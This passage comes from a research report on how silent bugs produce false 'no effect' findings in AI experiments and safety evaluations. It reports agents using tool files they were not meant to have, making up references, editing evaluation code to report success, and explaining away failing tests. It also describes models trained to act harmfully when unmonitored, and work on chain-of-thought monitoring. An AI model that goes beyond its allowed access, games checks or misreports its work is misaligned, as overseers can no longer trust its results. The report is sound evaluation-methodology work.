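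Text missing from a prompt can make a model look faulty. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) used software written with an AI coding assistant to study models that ask unnecessary questions. At first, three models asked a question, received the answer and asked again in 45–67% of episodes. The program had left the model's own question out of the next prompt. When the team added it, the repeated questions disappeared in both models they retested.

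A bug in the model's code can also prevent it from using a correct prompt. In the same project, a reimplementation of the OLMo-3 model left one attention weight unfilled. As a result, activations at the last position were bit-for-bit identical whatever the prompt contained. An automatic check for identical activations caught this before the team analysed them.

### Tools that agents ignore, and tools they were not meant to have

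An experimenter can't assume that an agent will use a tool it has been given. DeepScientist's instructions told it to look up references in scholarly databases. Meng and colleagues went through the logs of the writing stage for all 15 of its papers and found no call to any retrieval tool. The agent had produced the references from memory, and 42 of the 201 matched no real publication. Because the agent never called the retrieval tools, its papers can't be used to judge whether those tools work.

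Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reports a benchmark task on which an agent worked for 41 turns without calling the tool under test. The task had passed every check that Jarmak's team made in advance. Jarmak dropped it from the tool comparison because both arms had effectively received the same treatment. Jarmak argues that recording "tool enabled" is not enough, and that the records should show how often the agent called the tool, with what arguments, how much text came back and when.

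The opposite problem is a contaminated control, in which the comparison group also receives the treatment. To find out how much the Kepler tools contributed, Wu gave six control agents the same model and games but only two basic programs, one for viewing the game and one for acting. The full set of tools was still on the same disk, and all six agents found it. Three copied the files, and the others wrote short programs that ran the originals. Each agent used the tools between 92 and 9,148 times.

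Wu had already published the conclusion that the tools' net advantage was roughly zero. But both groups of agents in the experiment had used the tools, so Wu withdrew every conclusion drawn from it. The tools' contribution remains unmeasured. A valid control would have to block access to the files and include tests that confirm the block works. Moving the agents to another folder would not be enough, since they could still read the rest of the disk.

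### What partial application does to the numbers

Often the treatment reaches some runs and misses others. If a share q of the treated runs receives it, and so does a share c of the control runs, the expected result is

measured difference = (q − c) × true effect

This assumes that the treatment would help the runs that received it as much as the ones that didn't. For a true effect of 10 points:

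| Treated runs that received it | Control runs that received it | Expected difference |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | 10 points |
| One in five | None | 2 points |
| All | Half | 5 points |
| All | All | 0 points |

The Kepler comparison belongs in the last row. The second row is harder to recognise because 2 points looks like an ordinary small gain. With 400 runs in each arm and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points, so a 10-point effect would stand out but a 2-point effect would not. Detecting the 2-point effect as reliably as the 10-point one would take 25 times as many runs, or 10,000 per arm.

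If the agent knows q, it can estimate the full effect by dividing the measured difference by q: 2 / 0.2 = 10 points. The standard error grows by the same factor, from 3.5 to almost 18 points, so the correction doesn't make a small experiment more conclusive. The formula also applies only if each run received either the whole treatment or none of it. Steering every run at half strength, for example, may not produce half the effect.

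When an agent can choose whether to call a tool, the runs in which it does are rarely a random sample. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It never calls the tool on the 50 easy ones and succeeds on 90% of them. It always calls the tool on the 50 hard ones, which raises its success rate on them from 30% to 50%.

| Comparison (invented numbers) | With access | Without access | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
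| All tasks in both arms | 70% | 60% | +10 points |
| Only hard tasks in both arms | 50% | 30% | +20 points |
| Only hard tasks with access, all tasks without | 50% | 60% | −10 points |

The 10-point gain is the effect of offering the tool, and 20 points is the effect of using it. Both are legitimate results. The 10-point loss comes from discarding runs without tool calls in the treated arm only, which leaves that arm with harder tasks. Jarmak's rule avoids this by comparing the arms on the same tasks and fixing the exclusion criterion before anyone sees the outcomes.

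*OpenVLHarness* (2026) uses a related comparison for an agent that answers questions about images. Across about 123,000 attempts, it measures the agent's gain over the same model without tools, separately for questions where the agent called a given tool and questions where it didn't. If the gain is the same in both groups, that tool alone can't explain it. The paper treats these results as correlational because the agent chose when to call each tool.

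Applying an intervention unevenly can create a false effect as well as hide a real one. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, compared how well two models from different companies write tests that catch planted bugs. An early analysis found a huge difference, with a p-value of 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶. However, a limit on output length had been cutting off the wordier model's replies, so one arm often received only part of its treatment. That limit caused almost all of the difference, and the corrected analysis found no significant effect.

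### Signs that nothing changed

The clearest warning that an intervention wasn't applied is that two arms of the experiment give outputs that are identical to the last digit. If the seed is fixed and the hardware gives repeatable results, an intervention that changes nothing will leave both arms with exactly the same numbers. Identical numbers can also be correct. Language models process text from left to right, so changing the end of a prompt can't affect the activations at the beginning. A small edit may also shift the model's scores without changing which word it picks, so it is better to compare the raw scores, called logits, than the final text or the accuracy.

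Different outputs are weaker evidence that an intervention was applied than identical outputs are that it was not. If two arms run the same code on 100 tasks each, with random sampling and a 50% chance of success on each task, their scores will match exactly about 6% of the time and differ by between 5 and 6 points on average. An agent that sees 53% and 47% may conclude that the intervention had an effect, even if it was never applied. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) measures this variation by repeating runs with an unchanged configuration.

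Weights that are the same before and after training are another strong sign that the intervention wasn't applied. But a change in some weights doesn't prove that the right ones changed. In the prompt-safety study, for example, the last layer trained normally. The comparison has to cover each group of parameters separately, and it should use the file that the evaluation loads.

If the log covers every way of reaching a tool and records no calls, the agent didn't use the tool. Recorded calls are less informative, because a call can fail or the agent can ignore the answer. Kepler included a planning program that crashed every time an agent called it. The agents wrote their own replacements and kept scoring well, and the fault remained through five rounds of experiments. Wu now runs every tool in a separate test.

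### The manipulation check

A manipulation check measures whether the intervention took place, separately from its effect. The term comes from experimental psychology, where researchers who try to make participants sad might first ask how sad they feel, before measuring how sadness affects their decisions. For the steering experiment, the check could look like this:

```python
# invented
plain = run(model, prompt)
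with steering(layer=12, strength=0.0):
    off = run(model, prompt)
with steering(layer=12, strength=4.0):
    on = run(model, prompt)

moved = on.hidden[12] - plain.hidden[12]
valid = (torch.equal(off.logits, plain.logits)                  # the hook alone does nothing
         and torch.allclose(moved, 4.0 * direction, atol=1e-3)  # the edit has the right size
         and not torch.equal(on.logits, plain.logits))          # the edit reaches the output
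result["status"] = "valid" if valid else "invalid"
```

The comparison at zero strength also protects against noise. If the hardware gave slightly different results each time, that comparison would fail, so the agent couldn't mistake the noise for an effect of steering. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of steering in a model that reads images and text, made this comparison before any analysis and found the logits identical to the last bit. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) applies the same idea to adapters by requiring that switching the adapter off restore the base model's output exactly. Neither comparison shows that the intervention works when it is on, so the other two conditions are still necessary.

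The evidence depends on the type of intervention:

| Intervention | With the intervention | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| New prompt text | The text sent to the model contains the change | The text is otherwise the same |
| Edited activations | The chosen activations move by the intended amount | The output matches the untouched model |
| Adapter | Its weights are not zero, and the output changes | Switching it off restores the original output |
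| Training | Every intended group of parameters changes | Frozen parameters stay the same |
| Tool access | The agent makes at least one successful call | Attempts to reach the tool fail |
| Removed component | The component never runs | The component runs |

Zavattari and colleagues built the prompt check into their program. It compares the finished prompts in each matched pair and will not run if they differ outside the lines the experiment is meant to vary.

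A check that relies on the outcome can't confirm that the intervention was applied. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested whether files of project instructions help agents write code. Its "manipulation-validity probe" covered two tasks on which the agents had nearly succeeded, and the instructions never turned a failure into a success. This is useful evidence about the effect, but the result would be the same whether the agents never read the file or read it without benefit. A log of the text that the agents received would distinguish these cases.

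### Invalid is not the same as null

A null result requires evidence that the intervention was applied and made no measurable difference. If an agent can't verify that the intervention was applied, the run is invalid, and the agent should either repair and repeat it or report it separately.

Some systems already record failed runs separately from valid results. *EvoCast* (2026) describes a research agent that removes parts of a forecasting model to learn which ones matter. Only ablations with a valid evaluation count as evidence, and crashes go into a separate record of engineering failures. However, a run can still finish normally without its ablation being applied. *HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark, likewise reports unfinished runs separately and never counts them as safe.

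A single score can also hide whether an intervention had no effect or was never applied. *Harness-R1* (2026) trains a model to write patches that improve another agent, and rewards each patch by how much the agent's score changes. A patch that can't be installed or does nothing gets a reward of zero, but so does a working patch that leaves the average score unchanged. This is reasonable for training, since neither patch improves the agent's score, but a researcher who saw only the zeros couldn't tell which patches had really been tested.

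An experiment also needs situations in which its treatment would apply. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) describes a planned test of a memory system that warns a coding agent when it is about to rebuild something that already exists. For 14 days, the system will stop showing the warnings but keep recording when each one would have appeared. If the agent rebuilds nothing during that time, the result counts against the warnings only if at least five would have appeared. With fewer than five, the team must report the result as inconclusive.

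## When does a silent bug pass for a finding of "no effect" in AI safety work?

A false null, in which a real effect or capability goes undetected, is harder to notice than a false success. When a model breaks into a test server, evaluators can read its commands and rerun them to see whether the server opens, even if the scoring code is faulty. The log shows a zero when the model fails, but it would show the same zero if the server had been down, a tool had crashed or the grader had rejected a correct answer.

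Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can set a lower bound on what a system can do but not an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the testers got the best out of it. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error, in a test. Another team then gave it a better scaffold, the program that supplies a model's tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% with one attempt each and 100% with several. Barnett and Thiergart attribute the gap to the scaffold, but a bug that blocked most of the exploits could have produced the same 5%.

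Successes need checking too. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists agents that found the answers to hacking challenges in online blogs, and others that edited the evaluation code to report success. In those cases, though, anyone who reads the transcript can see what the agent did.

### Dangerous-capability tests

A failed attempt counts as evidence only if the model had a fair chance to succeed. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 attempts at hacking challenges, in which an agent has to find a hidden string called a flag. Nine anonymised models had each tried 71 challenges ten times.

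About 30% of the attempts by one model, B4, ran to roughly 800 messages. In those attempts, 95% of B4's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", usually typed into the tool for submitting flags. B4 used that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The pass rate alone would have made B4 look bad at hacking, but UK AISI couldn't say whether B4 could solve challenges it had never tried, and called this a serious fault in its own results.

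The refusals came from the model, not from faulty code, but they affect the result the same way a bug that blocks every attempt would. Someone who got around the refusals might find the model much more capable than its score suggests.

In the same transcripts, two models from one developer hardly used any reasoning tokens, although the researchers had set reasoning to "high" for all the reasoning models. The setting may not have been applied, but the researchers don't explain why. AIGazine's *GPT-5 Benchmark Error* describes a case with a known cause, in which a bug in code from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, caused GPT-5 to run at medium reasoning effort when it was set to high. The corrected score was only slightly higher, and GPT-5's overall rating was the same at both levels.

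### What zero successes can show

Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 300 times and never succeeds. If p is its true success rate and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

If every attempt fails, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3 divided by the number of attempts. Ruling out a success rate of 1% takes 299 straight failures, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi work out exact tests and apply them to published evaluations. They find that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities used too few trials to support their policy claims.

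The calculation assumes independent attempts, but repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the 300 failures are six attempts at each of 50 tasks, and the model either always succeeds or always fails at any given task, the evaluators have only 50 independent observations, and the upper bound on the share of such tasks the model can do is 5.8%.

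A shared bug does more damage. Let b be the probability that the test contains a fault that blocks every success. The chance of seeing no successes in n attempts becomes

P(no successes) = b + (1 − b)(1 − p)ⁿ

With b at 2%, the bound from 300 attempts loosens from 1.0% to 1.2%. With b at 5%, the result can't exclude any value of p at the 95% level, because even a model that would succeed every time in a working test would have at least a 5% chance of showing no successes. Running more attempts wouldn't help, because any bug would affect all of them.

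Evaluators can correct the bound if they know which attempts were invalid. If 90 of the 300 were refusals, 210 valid failures remain, and the bound is 1.4%. This still assumes that the model didn't refuse the tasks it could have done.

Broken tasks can also produce a false null result about reliability. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, where length is how long the task takes a person. METR (2026) estimates that measuring the horizon at 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths. If 2% of those tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

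### Tests of safety methods

In tests of safety training, a null result can mean that the bad behaviour has gone. Liu, in *The Engineering Foundations in Empirical AI Safety*, imagines an experiment on reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). A bug holds the reward at zero, so the agent learns nothing and acts at random. To a reviewer, the agent seems to be avoiding reward hacking. Such bugs matter more as people hand over the judging to software. Anthropic has used Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers that try to fix one alignment failure at a time, and it uses a benchmark rather than a person to judge whether a fix works. If a bug in the benchmark's code made it miss the bad behaviour, useless fixes would pass.

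A null result can also mean that a safety method did nothing. Suppose half of all proposed methods work. An experiment with sound code detects a working method 90% of the time (its power) and reports an effect for a useless method 5% of the time. Suppose also that each experiment has a 20% chance of a bug that makes it return a null result whether or not the method works.

| Out of 1,000 experiments | Sound code | 20% chance of a blocking bug |
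|---|---|---|
| Nulls for methods that work | 50 | 140 |
| Nulls for methods that don't | 475 | 480 |
| Chance that a null hides a real effect | 9.5% | 22.6% |
| Chance that a positive result is correct | 94.7% | 94.7% |

Allowing for the possible bug more than doubles the chance that a null result is wrong, from 50 in 525 to 140 in 620. The last row doesn't change, because a run with the bug never reports an effect.

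A larger experiment helps only partly. Even with 100% power, 17.2% of null results would hide a real effect, because the 100 working methods tested with faulty code would still appear to have no effect. Lowering the chance of a bug helps more. If a positive control, a run in which a known effect must appear, cut that chance from 20% to 2%, 11.0% of null results would hide a real effect at the original power.

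Null results in practice usually have several possible explanations. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains from a method found by Anthropic's agents vanished when the company tried it in production. Anthropic noted that its agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and datasets they work with, so the method may not transfer. But the researchers evaluated it in only one simple way, and another might have shown a benefit. A bug in the production test could also explain the result, though the article doesn't mention one.

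### Interpretability experiments

Interpretability researchers often search a model's activations for a direction that controls some behaviour. Failing to find one may reflect the limits of the search rather than the absence of a direction. The Poser paper, which introduced a set of models trained to choose harmful options only when a scenario says nobody is monitoring them, reports a search that averaged differences in activations. The search found nothing when it used only prompts that described good monitoring. The later post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes a different method that optimises a vector on a single prompt. Adding the resulting vector made the models choose harmful options under monitoring, and subtracting it suppressed those choices when there was no monitoring.

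The earlier null result would have looked the same if the researchers' code had added the vector at the wrong layer or failed to add it at all, though nobody has attributed the result to a bug.

Some null results come with evidence that the intervention took place. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* tests whether a model notices when someone adds a concept's vector to its activations. Lindsey had reported that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sometimes did. The replication varied the injection's strength and layer and found no clear instance in Llama. The post also quotes garbled output, which overly strong injections tend to produce, so the edit probably reached the model. There could still be a subtler bug, such as a vector that doesn't represent the intended concept, or Llama may simply lack the ability.

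### A safety project run by an agent

A project that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, posted on the forum LessWrong shows how these problems combine when an agent writes the code. It concerns chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Monitoring is more reliable if models can't control what they write in their reasoning, so a low score on a test of that control is reassuring. Tests suggest that models mostly can't control it. In one test that the post cites, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions about its reasoning 2.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% for instructions about its final answer.

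People supplied the initial idea and access to code from METR. The agent designed and ran all the experiments and wrote a detailed report, which people condensed with AI help. The agent fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on METR's training data. Its compliance with kinds of formatting instruction not in the training data rose from 1.6% to 13.9%. The agent then trained a single steering vector on the same data and added it to the model's activations at layer 10, which raised compliance to 14.3%.

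To look for the cause, the agent also ran the model with and without the vector, then copied individual components' activations from the steered run into the unsteered one. Copying the attention patterns of some components in six late layers recovered more than 70% of the gain. The vector seemed to work mainly by making the model attend to the words that specified the format.

Redwood's team concludes that the low scores may reflect a failure to elicit an ability the model already had, since a single vector seems too simple to teach a new skill. If so, earlier tests produced a false null result without any bug. One commenter thought the team's inference was too strong, because training that adds a real ability might also change a model's weights in only a simple way.

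The people involved read little of the code and did not review it in detail. They checked that the experimental design made sense and the baselines were reasonable, mostly by reading the agent's report. They also used a language model as an automated reviewer and spot-checked that the code reproduced the reported results. They say so, rate the work's rigour as equal to or slightly below that of a typical project from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, and have released the code.

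Reproducing the results does little to rule out silent bugs, but there is other evidence for the positive findings. A reader can check whether the steered model's reasoning follows the requested format, and the agent confirmed that the vector didn't add bullet points or capital letters when nobody had asked for them.

The project's own null result has less support. The agent tried a simpler vector, the average difference between activations when the model complied and when it didn't. This helped somewhat with the kinds of instruction used to build it, so the code must have applied it in those runs, but the post reports 0% for the other kinds. That figure could mean either the compliance rate or the gain in compliance. A compliance rate of 0% would be worse than the untouched model's 1.6% and worth investigating, while a gain of 0% would mean the vector had no effect. Only the code or the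 raw outputs would settle whether the result reflects a real limit of the method or a mistake in the test.

### Documented faults, before and after

Published corrections show how much faulty tests can change a score. In the table, "people" means that the account describes a human team building the test.

| Test | Before | After | Who wrote the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 95% | People |
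| τ-Bench Airline, average of 13 agents | 20.8% | 40.0% | People |
| Epoch AI's tests, GPT-5 at high effort | Not given | Slightly higher | Epoch AI; no mention of agents |
| METR's 50% time horizons, recent models | Too high | Up to 20% lower | METR; no mention of agents |

CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce results from scientific papers using the original code and data. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the benchmark's developers ran each task three times by hand and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval from those runs. If all three runs gave exactly the same number, the interval had zero width, so an agent's answer could fail because of a rounding difference many decimal places down. Other tasks were ambiguous, and the grader rejected valid interpretations. The team accepted eight answers that the grader had marked wrong and removed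 a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online.

Switching the scaffold made an even larger difference. Before any of those corrections, Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the benchmark's standard scaffold and 78% with Claude Code.

Database and grading errors explain only a small part of the correction to τ-Bench Airline, a simulation of customer service. Kirgis and colleagues found problems in 25 of its 50 tasks and dropped them. An agent passes a task only if it succeeds in all five attempts. On average, agents passed 10.4 of the original 50 tasks (about 21%) and 10 of the remaining 25 (40%), so the dropped tasks had contributed almost nothing except failures. Only eight of the dropped tasks had database or grading errors, and removing just those would have raised the average to about 25% at most. The other 17 had ambiguous instructions or expected answers that contradicted the airline's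 policy.

Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing such tasks raises the average even if the tasks are fair. But they checked each task by hand, and the language models that helped them judged the answers without seeing the official results.

Other corrections are harder to use because they leave out details or coincide with other changes. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, one of METR's sets of tasks, that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%, but they don't give the original or corrected score. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude 4 records a correction to the results of one evaluation but gives neither the figures nor the cause. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR removed 15 tasks and changed 53, partly because of scoring errors, and added 73 new ones. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to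 214 minutes, but METR attributes most of the changes in its estimates to the new mix of tasks and to random noise.

None of these accounts attributes the faulty code to an agent. There are few documented cases of agent-written code hiding an effect in safety work, and the clearest case in this report's sources of a bug in agent-written code passing for "no effect" comes from biology, in the body-clock model that Fei and colleagues describe. The shortage of safety cases doesn't show that agents write better test code than people. Established benchmarks have had many users over several years to find their faults, while the agent may be the only reader of its own experiment code.

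### Which nulls get debugged?

People tend to look for bugs when a result surprises or disappoints them. A researcher who invented a safety method will probably look for a bug behind a null result, but a developer waiting to release a model has less reason to question a finding that the model can't build weapons. There is little direct evidence on how much this affects safety work, although some published procedures check successes more closely than failures.

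UK AISI reads transcripts from its published capability evaluations by hand to check that cheating hasn't inflated the scores. METR has several people review runs that look like reward hacking. Both organisations also look for false failures. METR adjusts its scaffold on a small set of practice tasks and checks whether the model had a large enough token budget. UK AISI studied refusals to find such failures. But METR's run-by-run human review concentrates on suspicious successes.

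An unwelcome test result can expose a fault, as it did at Anthropic. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* quotes the company as saying that, in tests, Claude 4 models often obeyed system prompts that asked for harmful behaviour. While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing such prompts, though it doubts that this was the sole cause. If the tests had missed the behaviour, the company would have had much less reason to check which datasets it had used.

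Expected failures can hide bugs even when nobody wants the failures. When the CORE-Bench team built its benchmark, the best agent scored about 20%, so a few wrongly graded answers didn't stand out among the real failures. They became noticeable only once an agent could solve nearly everything else.

Bugs can also create false alarms, so not every fault makes AI look safer than it is. If the 20% bug in the earlier example always reported an effect instead of always hiding one, the chance that a positive result was correct would fall from 94.7% to 79.3%. The two kinds of bug differ in how often evaluators find them. If a set of tests contains 20 bugs of each kind, and evaluators find 90% of those behind false successes but only 30% of those behind false nulls, two false successes and 14 false nulls remain.

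This argument is strongest for claims that a model did a particular thing, because a person can check whether it did. It is weaker for averages and trends. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the METR error in the table. The error was in the step that fits a curve to each model's success rates on tasks of different lengths, where an unintended penalty made the curves too shallow. For the strongest models, this raised the task length at which the curve fell to 50%, so they looked more capable than they were. It also generally lowered the length at which models succeeded 80% of the time, which understated their reliability. Reading transcripts could not have revealed the error, because it came after the individual runs were scored.

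## Why does the agent that wrote the code not notice?

An agent should be well placed to find its own silent bugs, because it wrote the code, can read every output, and can run the program again. When a bug remains anyway, either the agent never saw that anything was wrong, or it saw a problem and carried on. Better tests can help only in the first case.

### Nothing tells the agent to stop

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that research agents use much the same machinery as agents that fix ordinary software, but without the hidden tests that expose a plausible but wrong patch. If the agent's only sign of success is that the program ran, it stops debugging the first time the program finishes without an error, regardless of what the program computed.

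An error can go many steps without a visible sign. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs by seven models from 2025 on command-line tasks. Human annotators, working from drafts by a language model, marked three points in each run: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first outward sign of trouble, if there was one. The median decisive error came at step 7, and the median point past recovery at about step 12. Among runs that showed a sign, the median first sign came at about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

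In one of these runs, an agent tried to move into a project's folder before building a website there. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked and built the whole site in the wrong folder. The first error message came at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder was not a repository. An experiment may have no later step that exposes the mistake.

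Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a second model could spot failing runs as they happened. This monitor read the beginning of a run and judged whether the run could still recover. One version was given only the task's name, and the other was also given the task's main requirements. The table shows the share of unrecoverable runs that the monitor flagged.

| Kind of decisive error | Task name only | With the requirements |
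|---|---|---|
| Problem in the computing environment | 38% | 42% |
| Unchecked false assumption | 15% | 32% |
| Missing knowledge or skill | 12% | 30% |
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |
| All | 18.2% | 28.8% |

Environment problems are visible in the agent's behaviour because commands fail and the agent struggles. But an agent that has ignored a requirement looks like it is making good progress, and the monitor missed more than three quarters of these cases even when it had the requirements. Silent bugs are like ignored requirements, since the code is wrong only in relation to what someone wanted it to compute.

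Missing error signals can explain at most part of the problem. Signals appeared in 72% of the failed runs and 74% of the successful ones, but the agent reacted to at least one before it was too late in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones. Some of that gap may exist because easier errors produce clearer messages. But the annotators also judged that the agent already had the information it needed to avoid the decisive error in 57.9% of the failed runs, and lacked the knowledge or skill in only 32.8%.

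### Tests that contain the same mistake

Agents often have more evidence than a clean exit, because they write tests. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) measured how reliable those tests are. Ten current agents built 73 software features in two to ten stages, with each stage building on the agent's own earlier code. Hidden tests checked every stage, but the agents never saw the results.

The agents' own tests were passing at the end of 73.8% of the stages. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, barely more than the 50.4% of all stages. The agents' own tests therefore passed for about 77% of the correct stages and about 70% of the faulty ones, which makes them close to useless for telling correct code from faulty code.

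Agents miss some of these bugs because their tests cover too little. But Wang and colleagues found 239 stages that failed the hidden tests even though the agent had started from working code, tested every listed criterion and seen its tests pass. In over half of these, the logic was wrong or the agent had misread the specification. The first author then checked the first failed expectation in a sample of 60. In 46 of them, the specifications stated or implied the expected behaviour, but the agent's test of that feature checked for the wrong result.

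The same thing can easily happen in an experiment. An agent that causes the double label shift described earlier will probably test that the labels have moved one place before they reach the library, and this test will pass despite the bug.

If misreading the task is the cause, an agent should repeat its mistake when it starts afresh. *Confident and Wrong* tests this by having four models try to fix each of 50 software bugs five times. GPT-5 submitted a wrong patch in all five runs for 19 of the bugs, and Llama 4 did so for 33. For one bug, the right fix was to delete a conversion that changed the user's data. Claude thought the task was to add a warning and keep the old behaviour, and did that in all five runs. GPT-5 misread the task the same way and also failed every time.

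The paper calls the repeated wrong patches nearly identical, which is too strong. On a scale where 1 means identical text, their similarity averaged 0.18 to 0.39, depending on the model. The 0.01 baseline comes from patches for unrelated bugs, and any two attempts at the same bug would probably be more alike than that. A measure of similarity in meaning gave 0.80 to 0.91, but also about 0.5 for unrelated patches. The case studies are better evidence of a fixed misreading than these averages.

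Different models also tend to fail on the same bugs. GPT-5 failed on 19 and Llama 4 on 33. They had 17 of these bugs in common, an overlap of 0.49 (shared bugs divided by bugs in either set). If the two models had failed independently, they would have shared about 12 or 13. Eight bugs went unsolved by every model in every run. Some of the overlap may just mean that certain bugs are hard, but it still makes a second model less likely to catch the first one's mistakes than if their failures were independent.

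Asking the agent to think first barely changed its success rate. With instructions to state its understanding of the bug before editing, GPT-5 went from 44.4% to 46.0%, and Claude went from 65.2% to 64.8%. With instructions to write a failing test first, GPT-5 succeeded 44.0% of the time. An agent that has misread the task will state its misreading or write a test based on it.

A checker can also inherit an omission from the code it is based on. In the "41/41" case from *Into the Unknown*, described at the start, Claude Fable 5 built its completion checker from a launch script that already left out four planned runs. Lee and colleagues add that the agent kept trusting this checker in its later reviews. It never compared the checker with the original plan, the only document that listed the missing runs.

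*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) found the same weakness in a more controlled setting. Agents wrote programs for jobs such as playing a video game or managing a simulated service, along with checks meant to raise an alarm if something the program relied on stopped being true. The researchers then changed the environment so that some programs failed. In four of the five domains, the checks missed at least half of the failures.

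One program played a game in which a submarine rescues divers. Its check confirmed that reaching a diver added one to the number on board. After the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check had nothing to test and raised no alarm when rescues fell to zero. In that game, the agents' own checks missed 52% of the failures, while a one-line rule that compared the number of successes with the usual number missed 7%. These failures came from changed environments, not coding mistakes, but a check that never applies would miss either kind.

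### What a shared misreading costs

How many silent bugs remain after a check depends partly on whether the check is independent. Suppose 20% of an agent's scripts contain a silent bug, and a checker with its own understanding of the task misses the bug in 30% of those scripts. Then 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% of all the scripts still contain a bug after the check.

Now suppose that for half of the buggy scripts, the checker shares the misreading that caused the bug. It misses all of those and 30% of the rest, or 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 65% overall, so 13% of all scripts keep a bug.

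| Scripts that still contain a bug (invented numbers) | Independent checks | Misreading shared half the time |
|---|---|---|
| After one check | 6% | 13% |
| After three checks | 0.5% | 10.3% |

Repeating the check makes the gap much wider. Three independent checks remove almost every bug, but three checks that share the misreading can't get below 10%, because repetition can't expose a mistake that the checker shares. The 65% is invented but not extreme, since in *FeatureArc* the agents' own tests were passing at the end of about 70% of the faulty stages.

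This may be one reason extra time for review helped so little in *Into the Unknown*. When Lee and colleagues compared different papers by the same agent, longer runs had no better integrity scores than shorter ones. Harder papers may take longer, so the comparison doesn't prove that extra review is useless.

### Accepting weak evidence

Even a good check doesn't help if the agent doesn't take its result seriously. Lee and colleagues read the working records behind 64 randomly chosen submissions. In 58 of them, the agent treated a limited check as proof that a broader requirement was met, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. The paper describes the pool of 105 submissions it sampled from as covering all nine agents, but 105 is the output of only seven, so the sample probably leaves out the two best-behaved agents.

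Agents in *FeatureArc* often explained away their own failing tests. Of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent blamed the failure on something unrelated or already broken in 321. The agents could have checked by running the same test on the code as it stood before the stage began, but they did so in only 23 of the 321 cases, so they mostly had no evidence either way. They weren't always wrong, since 45.2% of the stages that ended with failing tests passed the hidden ones.

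Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied how AI agents handle evidence in scientific tasks such as identifying unknown chemicals and running molecular simulations. They sampled records from more than 25,000 runs and had a language model label each step as, for example, stating a hypothesis, gathering evidence or updating a belief. In 68% of the sampled records, the agent gathered a result and moved on without using it. The agent revised a belief after evidence had refuted it in only 26% of them. People also labelled 25 records, and their labels matched the model's 95.7% of the time.

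Those figures need some care because the agents ran on models that are now old (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open model from OpenAI). The habit of ignoring results was also most common, at 82%, in tasks with a known procedure, where the agents did best. Ignoring a result is often harmless when the next step would have been the same. It is dangerous when the result is the only sign of a bug, and the study doesn't measure how often that happens.

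In Eulig's *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), agents defended claims that their own data contradicted. Their task was to find a feature of the light recorded in a simulated detector that distinguishes muons from electrons. In 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6, and 3 of 8 runs with two other models, the agent's method worked on the data it presented, but the agent gave an explanation that conflicted with that data or claimed that its explanation held far beyond it.

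Five of the runs came with background notes that included a false claim about the particles. All five agents checked it against their data and rejected it. One of them then justified its choice of method by saying that the muons' light naturally spreads over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. It had not tested this claim, and its own table gave 6.73. The agents' answers were right, so these were not silent bugs, and a single simulation with so few runs can't show how common this is. But it does show that an agent can reject someone else's mistake without checking its own claims as carefully.

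### Seeing the problem and going on

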